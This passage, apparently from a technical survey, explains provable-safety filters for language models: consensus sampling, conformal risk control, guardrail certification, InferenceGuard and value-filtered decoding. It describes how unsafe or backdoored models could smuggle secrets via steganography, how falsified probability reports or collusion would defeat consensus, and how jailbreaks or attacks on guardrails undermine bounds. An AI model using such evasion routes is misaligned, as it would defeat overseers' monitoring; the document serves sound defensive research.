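Suppose A and B are safe. Whatever probability C assigns to an output, the middle of the three probabilities is at least the smaller of A's and B's, so Z is at least half their overlap. With an overlap of 0.2, the program abstains with probability at most 0.9^R, which is 35% for 10 rounds and below 1% for 44. The general theorem requires a majority of the models to be safe, and it bounds the probability of abstaining by (1 − Δ/s)^R, where Δ is the overlap of the k − s + 1 safe models that overlap most.

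### How much a bad model can smuggle out

The risk bound covers steganography if U is the set of outputs that decode to a particular secret. A safe model would produce such an output only by accident, and consensus sampling is at most R times as likely to produce one.

Kalai and colleagues also limit how much information unsafe models can pass on in each answer. They prove that the output has the same distribution as in a simpler procedure, in which the safe models supply R candidates and the unsafe models can influence only which candidate the user receives, or whether the program abstains. A choice among these R + 1 options conveys at most log₂(R + 1) bits. At R = 7, each answer leaks at most 3 bits. Leaks accumulate with use, but leaking a 20-digit credit card number (67 bits) would take at least 23 answers.

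### Two small experiments

The first experiment used strings of 64 bits instead of text. One safe source was fair, making each bit 0 or 1 with equal probability, the other produced 1 with probability 52%, and the unsafe source fixed up to 16 secretly chosen positions to encode a message. Consensus sampling suppressed long messages much more than short ones, because a fair source produces a given m-bit message by chance with probability 2^(−m). If both safe sources were fair, 0.8% of the output strings would contain an 8-bit message, about twice the rate expected by chance.

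In the second, the open image model Janus-Pro-7B generated pictures for 30 prompts. The unsafe source hid a made-up credit card number in each of its pictures, and a decoder could recover the number every time. With k = 3 and s = 2, consensus sampling never returned any of these pictures. It abstained on 37% of the prompts with one round, 23% with two, 10% with three and none with four. With so few prompts, the true rate of unsafe pictures could be as high as 12%.

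This case was easy because both safe sources were the same model, so their overlap was complete, and the unsafe source gave its own picture a probability of 1, which made it conspicuous. The hiding scheme can be harder to detect, because its pictures, averaged over its secret keys, have the same distribution as ordinary ones. If the unsafe source had reported ordinary probabilities while drawing with its secret key, the program would have accepted every hidden message from that source. Kalai and colleagues exclude such false reports from their analysis. The operator can guard against them by sampling each token from the probabilities a model reports, instead of accepting finished answers from it.

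### Why long text is the hard case

Two safe models can agree completely on what to say and still give the same long answer very different probabilities. Suppose model A writes "don't" instead of "do not" 70% of the time and model B does so 30% of the time, and an answer contains many such independent choices. C gives all of these answers zero probability.

| Choices in the answer | Overlap of A and B | Rounds needed to answer 99% of the time |
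|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 13 |
| 10 | 0.198 | 45 |
| 50 | 0.0033 | 2,800 |
| 200 | 3.7 × 10⁻⁹ | 2.5 billion |

With 200 choices, 1/Z is about 540 million, so the safe models' average risk would have to be below 6 × 10⁻¹⁸ to meet the target of 3.2 × 10⁻⁹.

Overlap declines more slowly if each model is consistent within an answer. A model that has used contractions in the first half of an answer will probably keep using them, even if it usually doesn't. If A and B each made the choice once and stuck to it, the overlap would stay at 0.6 for any length. But Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that overlap may be exponentially small for existing language models, and they cite experiments by Vyas and colleagues in which overlap was low even between models trained by the same method.

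They suggest several ways around this. Short, constrained outputs such as yes-or-no decisions or chemical formulas leave less room for differences in style. For longer answers, a small trusted model could do all the writing, while each large model gives it a short hint or checks the result. The versions would then share one style, though the small model would have to be good enough to use the hints. They also suggest multiplying the chance of acceptance by 2^L, capped at 1. This reduces abstention, but it also multiplies the risk bound by 2^L and lets up to L more bits leak.

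### Reliable Consensus Sampling

*Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) removes abstention altogether. Its method, Reliable Consensus Sampling, runs the same R rounds but remembers the rejected candidates. If every round fails, it enters a "trace phase":

1. It keeps the candidates with the highest chances of acceptance, up to s of them.
2. For each one, it adds up the k − s highest probabilities that the models gave it.
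3. It serves the candidate with the largest sum.

The risk bound gains an extra term:

q(U) ≤ R × (average risk of the safe models) + (1 − Z)^R × ρ(U),

where ρ(U) is the chance that the trace phase serves an unsafe answer. The paper assumes that unsafe models are a minority and argues that the extra term becomes negligible as R grows, because Z is above zero. But Z can be above zero and still be billionths, as in the last row of the table above. For any practical R the extra term is then almost equal to ρ(U), which the proof doesn't limit.

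The trace phase can also favour a bad model. If R is no larger than s, the first step discards nothing. Suppose k = 3, s = 2 and R = 2, and the program has rejected both candidates from the earlier example, but C now gives the second a probability of 0.9. The highest probability from any model is 0.03 for the first candidate and 0.9 for the second, so the program serves the second, even though A and B give it almost no probability.

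The experiments built the safe distributions from three Qwen models' outputs on two sets of harmful requests, and simulated unsafe models by distorting these distributions. Nobody judged whether the answers were harmful. The paper's "safe rate" is the share of runs that end with an answer from a safe model, so an abstention lowers it just as an unsafe answer does. Subtracting the safe rate and the abstentions from 100% gives the share of answers from unsafe models:

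| Unsafe models | Method | From safe models | From unsafe models | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A minority | Consensus sampling | 20.4% | 7.8% | 71.8% |
| A minority | Reliable version | 82.9% | 17.1% | 0% |
| Half | Consensus sampling | 15.8% | 11.7% | 72.5% |
| Half | Reliable version | 81.5% | 18.5% | 0% |
| Colluding | Consensus sampling | 1.5% | 15.6% | 83.0% |
| Colluding | Reliable version | 67.9% | 32.1% | 0% |

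The reliable version is far more useful, and a larger share of the answers it serves come from safe models. But in the first and last settings, it serves answers from unsafe models about twice as often as the original method does. If one bad answer is much worse than many missing ones, the original method did better in all three settings. The high abstention rates suggest that (1 − Z)^R was around 0.7 or 0.8 in these tests, which is far from negligible.

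In another variant, when someone finds that a served answer was unsafe, the program identifies the model that gave the answer the highest probability and excludes that model from similar tasks. About 90% of the models it identified were unsafe. This can't help with harms that nobody can detect afterwards.

### Failures that all the models share

The acceptance rule depends only on probabilities. If the first candidate in the earlier example were a harmful answer, the program would still accept it 86% of the time. The method therefore protects against a fault in one model, such as a backdoor planted during its training, but not against a jailbreak that works on all the models.

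In a November 2025 talk on his and his colleagues' work, Adam Kalai said that models might have a 5% chance of being jailbroken, and that a guarantee capping the risk at ten times that level isn't very useful. He recommends the method for harms that an aligned model would almost never produce.

Even if each model fails on 5% of prompts, a group could help if its members failed on different prompts. With three such models, two or more would fail together on only 0.7% of prompts if their failures were independent, but on 5% if they shared all their failures.

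Models from different companies share many of their errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, whereas random choice among the wrong options would give 33%. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. Part of the agreement arises because some wrong options are more plausible than others, but shared errors weaken consensus sampling whatever their cause.

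Two later papers found similar patterns. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini correlated at 0.77 on average over 568 questions, compared with the usual 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) tested GPT-4.1 and three Claude models on 46 difficult science questions, six of which all four models got wrong. When asked again, the models tended to repeat their shared wrong answers. This is the worst case for consensus sampling, because it accepts answers that every model considers highly probable. The 46-question sample was very small, though, and none of these studies tested harmful requests.

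Choosing models that differ more might reduce shared failures. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, measured how differently 38 models write by checking how well a compression program could use patterns common to two models' answers. They then compared the models' errors on ten other benchmarks, correcting for tempting wrong options. The pairs that wrote most differently still agreed on wrong answers more often than chance, but their agreement beyond chance was 48% lower than that of the most similar pairs. How much the answers differed in meaning, measured separately, made almost no difference to shared errors.

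This is a problem for consensus sampling, because models that write differently will probably assign low probabilities to each other's answers. A group chosen to share fewer failures may therefore overlap less and so abstain more often.

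## Setting the threshold from labelled examples

Every filter described so far has a setting that an operator must choose, such as VALID's threshold in bits per token or the number of drafts in best-of-n. The proofs give a bound on risk for each setting, but calculating it requires knowing how often the reference model is unsafe. An operator would usually prefer to specify a tolerable risk and get a setting that achieves it. Conformal risk control uses labelled examples to find such a setting.

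### Conformal risk control

Suppose a company puts a ratio filter like VALID on its chatbot, with one attempt per prompt. It collects 199 prompts with one unfiltered answer each, and people label every answer safe or unsafe. The company can then count how many unsafe answers each threshold would have let through:

| Threshold (bits per token) | Unsafe answers let through | Adjusted risk |
|---|---|---|
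| 1 | 0 | 0.5% |
| 2 | 1 | 1% |
| 3 | 3 | 2% |
| 4 | 7 | 4% |

The adjusted risk includes one imaginary failure, so 3 failures in 199 cases become 4 in 200. The company chooses the loosest threshold whose adjusted risk is within its target. For a target of 2%, that threshold is 3 bits per token.

The guarantee requires the next case to be exchangeable with the old ones, meaning that every order of the 200 cases is equally likely. The new case is then equally likely to be any of the 200. If the company knew the new label, it could choose the loosest threshold that fails on at most 4 of them, and the new case would have at most a 2% chance of being a failure. The imaginary failure makes the actual threshold at least as strict, and a stricter filter never lets more unsafe answers through.

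According to *Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026), this argument works for any bounded loss that can only fall as the setting becomes more cautious. It needs no assumption about the model or the filter. But the 2% is an average over prompts and over the sets of examples the company might have collected, so an unlucky set can produce a threshold with a risk above 2%.

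Showing that a risk is very low still requires a great deal of data. With no failures among n examples, the adjusted risk is 1/(n + 1), so meeting the earlier target of 3.2 × 10⁻⁹ requires about 310 million labelled answers. Plain sampling needed three times as many but gave 95% confidence in the result.

Some losses can rise as a filter gets stricter. Suppose an answer contains two true claims, with confidence scores of 0.9 and 0.6, and a false one with a score of 0.8. Removing claims that score below 0.7 raises the false share of the remaining claims from a third to a half. Prinster and colleagues handle such losses by starting at the safest setting and loosening it step by step, stopping before the first setting whose loss exceeds the target. This makes the guarantee slightly weaker. How much weaker depends on how abruptly the loss changes and how much one example can shift the chosen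 setting.

They tested the method on medical answers from GPT-3.5-Turbo that another model had split into separate claims. The share of false claims stayed at or below every target they tested, and the method kept at least as many true claims as the alternatives, often many more.

### Calibrating a likelihood ratio

Conformal Policy Control applies the same idea to the distance between two models. It starts with a safe policy p, whose average risk is already at most the target α, and a new policy s that someone has optimised for reward. The served distribution is

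q(y) = min(s(y), b × p(y)) / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. If s gives an output more than b times its probability under p, the formula cuts it back to b × p(y) before rescaling. Suppose a pharmacy's chatbot can give three kinds of answer, of which only the reckless one is unsafe:

| Answer | Safe policy p | New policy s | Served, b = 1 | Served, b = 3 | Served, b = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
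| Cautious | 90% | 30% | 75% | 50% | 30% |
| Detailed | 9% | 50% | 22.5% | 45% | 50% |
| Reckless | 1% | 20% | 2.5% | 5% | 20% |

The chatbot follows p exactly when b is 1/3 or less, and follows s when b is 20 or more. The ratio-cap inequality applies with M = b/Z, which is 5 at b = 3. The reckless answer reaches that cap here, but the cap can greatly overstate the risk in other cases, because the outputs that are most likely under s relative to p may be harmless. Calibration instead estimates the risk from labelled answers.

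In the first round, these answers come from p. Each one gets a weight w = q(y)/p(y), so answers that q would give more often count for more. If B is the largest possible loss, the adjusted risk is

(Σ wᵢ × lossᵢ + w_max × B) / (Σ wᵢ + w_max).

The w_max terms again stand for one imaginary failure, now with the largest weight any output could have. The program raises b in small steps and keeps the last value before the adjusted risk exceeds α.

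Suppose the pharmacy has 1,000 labelled answers from p, exactly 10 of them reckless, and sets α to 5%. At b = 3 the adjusted risk is 5.5%, which is too high. At b = 2.5 the adjusted risk is just under 5%, the true risk is 4.5%, and the chatbot gives the detailed answer 41% of the time instead of 9%.

Simply picking the most ambitious policy whose estimated risk looks acceptable would not be safe. As with the maximum over learned values in offline reinforcement learning, the choice would favour policies whose risk the data happen to understate. The theorem accounts for this selection. It says that the average loss is at most

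α + max(α, B − α) × ε,

where ε is the average relative change in the chosen b when one labelled example replaces another. With α = 5%, B = 1 and ε = 2%, the bound is 6.9%. The proof needs no assumption about how the loss behaves, because the clipping formula is smooth by construction: a 1% increase in b changes the probability of any output by at most about 1%.

The theorem does make other assumptions:

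- The safe policy's average risk really is at most α.
- Every policy gives some probability to every output that the others can produce.
- Some value of b passes the test on the data collected.
- The program knows the exact weights.
- Prompts keep coming from the same distribution.

The exact weights require too much computation, so Prinster and colleagues treat all earlier policies as a single mixture and estimate w_max from the largest weight in a sample. For long text this estimate may be too low, because an output with a very large ratio may be too rare to appear in any sample.

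Allowing a larger ratio also requires more labels. If none of n labelled answers is unsafe, the adjusted risk is roughly w_max / (n + w_max) for B = 1. A ratio of 1,000 would require about 99,000 labelled answers at a target of 1%, and more than 300 billion at the target of 3.2 × 10⁻⁹.

The experiments used much looser targets. In one, a program chose which data points to label next in three datasets, on robot arms, aerofoils and healthcare use, and a constraint put some points off limits. The method kept violations at the 20% target and in some cases produced a more accurate final model than unrestricted selection.

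In another experiment, a language model with 14 million parameters designed sequences of 32 symbols for an artificial test of molecular design. Without control, the share of infeasible designs quickly rose above 80%. Allowing moderately high risks, above 60%, gave slightly better designs than no control, probably because the program wasted fewer trials. These results are useful for experimental design, where a failed trial costs money, but none of the experiments measured dangerous text.

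Prinster and colleagues say that the guarantee is suited to deciding whether to deploy a policy across a population and is less informative about a particular prompt. A new jailbreak is a worse problem because it changes the distribution of prompts, so the old examples no longer represent the new cases. The guarantee also depends on correct labels. If labellers recognise only half the harmful answers, a certified risk of 5% can mean a true risk of 10%.

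### A guarantee about a classifier's score

Other methods with formal guarantees don't need a safe policy. *C-SafeGen* (Kang, Chen and Li, 2026) uses a guardrail model, a classifier that gives each answer a probability of being unsafe. The guardrail checks the text each time the language model finishes a claim, which is roughly a sentence. If the guardrail flags the text, the program goes back to the end of the previous claim and samples again. If the program gets stuck, it adds noise to the language model's internal state.

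To certify a configuration, Kang and colleagues run it on a set of calibration prompts and average the guardrail's scores. Standard inequalities give an upper limit on the true average at a chosen confidence level. If all N scores are zero, the limit at 95% confidence is about 3/N, which is the rule of three again. To test many configurations, they use a second theorem that divides the permitted error among them, so that, with the chosen confidence, all the approved configurations meet the target.

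The main theorem is worded as a limit on the risk of an individual answer, but its proof limits only the average risk. If one answer in ten is certain to be unsafe and the rest are safe, the average risk is 10%. The limit certified from a large sample would be close to 10%, even though each unsafe answer has a risk of 100%.

Kang and colleagues also say that going back claim by claim, without the noise step, gives the same distribution as drawing whole answers and keeping only those the guardrail approves. The following example contradicts this. Suppose a model starts half its answers with a refusal and half with "Here is how", and the guardrail misses 10% of the harmful continuations after the second opening. Discarding whole answers would leave 5 harmful answers for every 50 refusals, a risk of 9%. The claim-by-claim program never revisits the opening once the guardrail has approved it.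 It keeps sampling continuations until the guardrail misses a harmful one, so the risk is 50%, the same as with no filter.

The tests used harmful requests from two benchmarks, with suffixes that an automated attack had optimised against two Llama models. Every configuration certified for a risk of 10% stayed below that level. The method took about 7 seconds per answer, or under 5 with caching, compared with more than 40 seconds for choosing the safest of ten answers. But the same guardrail steered the program and supplied the risk score, so if it scores a harmful answer as safe, the program serves that answer and the certified risk excludes it. Kang and colleagues acknowledge this dependence and warn that new attacks may undermine the bound. An attack that targeted the guardrail instead of the Llama models could do more damage.

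### "Almost surely safe"

*Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time* (Ji, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) uses the strongest wording. In mathematics, "almost surely" means "with probability 1". The paper's method, InferenceGuard, assumes a cost function that gives each token a safety cost of zero or more. An answer is safe if its total cost stays within a budget d.

The program tracks the remaining budget as it writes and imposes an infinite penalty if the budget runs out. A policy with any chance of exceeding the budget would therefore have an infinite expected penalty. So if the best policy has a finite expected cost, it exceeds the budget with probability zero.

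This holds for the best policy under an infinite penalty, which no program can compute for a real language model. InferenceGuard uses a large finite penalty, which allows rare violations. If a violation has a one-in-a-million chance and a penalty of 1,000, the expected penalty is only 0.001, which a slightly more helpful answer can outweigh. InferenceGuard also uses a search in place of the best policy. The model writes several continuations, and a small network called the critic uses the model's internal state to predict whether each will stay within budget and how helpful the finished answer will be. The program keeps the most promising continuations and repeats the process.

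Ji and colleagues tested this with a budget of 10 on a standard set of safety prompts. Beaver-7B, which already had safety training, stayed within budget on 100% of them, while Alpaca-7B, which had none, did so on 91.04%. The cost model therefore scored almost 9% of Alpaca-7B's answers as over budget, whereas under the theorem the ideal policy stays within budget almost surely.

If the cost model gives a harmful answer a low cost, even the ideal policy can produce it. If the critic is wrong, the search may drop a safe continuation or keep one that later exceeds the budget, and the theorem covers neither error. A jailbreak can also make safe continuations so rare that the search doesn't find any, even though the program encourages variety after failures. Ji and colleagues leave jailbreaks to future work.

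### Limiting unnecessary interventions

A filter can also do harm by interfering with good answers. *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding* (Einbinder, Davidov and colleagues, 2026) bounds how often this happens. The method defines V as the probability that the finished answer will be safe if the original model continues from the current text. At each step, it forbids tokens that would bring V below a threshold c and rescales the probabilities of the remaining tokens.

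With exact values, and as long as some token always passes, the filtered model is at least as safe as the original on every prompt. The bound on interventions comes from a likelihood ratio. Let a be the share of the original model's answers to a prompt that are safe, and define

S = P(text so far | unsafe answer) / P(text so far | safe answer) = ((1 − V)/V) × (a/(1 − a)).

S starts at 1. Along answers that turn out safe, its expected next value always equals its current value, like a gambler's money in a fair game. By Ville's inequality, the chance that such a quantity ever reaches a level t is at most 1/t. V falls below c exactly when S exceeds ((1 − c)/c) × (a/(1 − a)), so for a single prompt the chance of disturbing a safe answer is at most

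(c/(1 − c)) × ((1 − a)/a).

If 90% of the original answers are safe, this limit is 2.8% at c = 0.2, 11% at c = 0.5 and 44% at c = 0.8.

The real V is unknown, so a small network estimates it, and errors in the estimates can invalidate this argument. Einbinder and colleagues therefore use conformal risk control to set the threshold from a separate collection of safe answers. The limit on unnecessary interventions then holds on average even if the estimates are poor, as long as new safe answers resemble those in the collection. In the experiments, the rate of unnecessary interventions closely followed the target.

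That limit doesn't bound the probability of an unsafe answer. A filter that never intervenes satisfies the limit, and so does one that has learned nothing about safety but rarely intervenes. Jailbreaks can make the value estimate wrong without violating the guarantee. If every candidate token fails the test, the program picks the one with the highest estimated value, so it always produces an answer.

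The table compares the share of answers judged harmless on three datasets. Controlled decoding is an older method that raises the probability of high-value tokens exponentially.

| Dataset | Original model | Controlled decoding | Value filter | Permitted interventions on safe answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 84% | 90.5% | 93.5% | 45% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 76% | 79.5% | 93.5% | 85% |
| BeaverTails | 86% | 88.5% | 92.5% | 65% |

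The gains are large, but these settings allowed the filter to disturb roughly half to most of the safe answers. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct both labelled the training data and judged the results, so any type of harm it fails to detect would be missing from the labels and the evaluation. When Einbinder and colleagues added random noise to the value estimates, the filter still beat controlled decoding in all but one comparison. Errors affect a hard threshold only when they move a token across it, whereas every error affects the exponential formula.

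### Which policies a guard can enforce exactly

All these methods tolerate some errors. Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026), in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, ask when a program could make no errors. They define an exact guard as a program that blocks every forbidden output and passes every permitted one. If the language model can produce any finite string, an exact guard exists if and only if the set of forbidden outputs is decidable, which means that some algorithm can correctly determine, for every string, whether it is forbidden.

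If an algorithm decides the set, the guard can run it. Conversely, suppose an exact guard exists. We can then classify any string by trying all combinations of prompts and random seeds until the model produces it, and running the guard on it. This procedure always finishes, so the set is decidable.

An algorithm can check any output for banned phrases, but no algorithm can determine for every program whether it would perform a harmful action. If one could, we could add a harmful action that runs only after a given program finishes, and use the algorithm to determine whether the original program ever finishes. Alan Turing proved that no algorithm can do this in general. Under a policy that forbids harmful programs, any guard that blocks every forbidden output must therefore also block infinitely many permitted ones.

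Amer and colleagues note that a real service limits the length of its answers, which leaves a finite number of possible outputs. Any finite set is decidable, so an exact guard exists in principle, though nobody may know how to build it. Exact control can also be possible elsewhere in a system. A monitor that sees every action of a running program, and can stop each one, can enforce a ban on a named action such as deleting a file without having to predict from the code whether the program will try it.

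The theorem also does not set a minimum average error rate. For any distribution of outputs, some finite set of strings accounts for all but a millionth of the probability. A guard that allows only the permitted strings in this set never lets a forbidden output through, and it wrongly blocks a permitted one less than once in a million outputs. It still errs on infinitely many strings, but the model almost never produces them.

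A probability bound does not aim for perfect enforcement, and it can hold even when the forbidden set U is undecidable. For example, the ratio-cap inequality does not require testing whether an output belongs to U, and conformal calibration needs correct labels only for the examples in its sample.

A low average failure rate doesn't limit what an attacker can do. Suppose attackers account for one use in 1,000, get a forbidden output past the guard 10% of the time and cause at least $1 million of damage each time they succeed. The expected loss is then at least $100 per use, however rarely the guard fails on ordinary traffic. Amer and colleagues recommend replacing a rule that a system must never produce harmful output with a tolerated error rate for a specified distribution of use and adversary.
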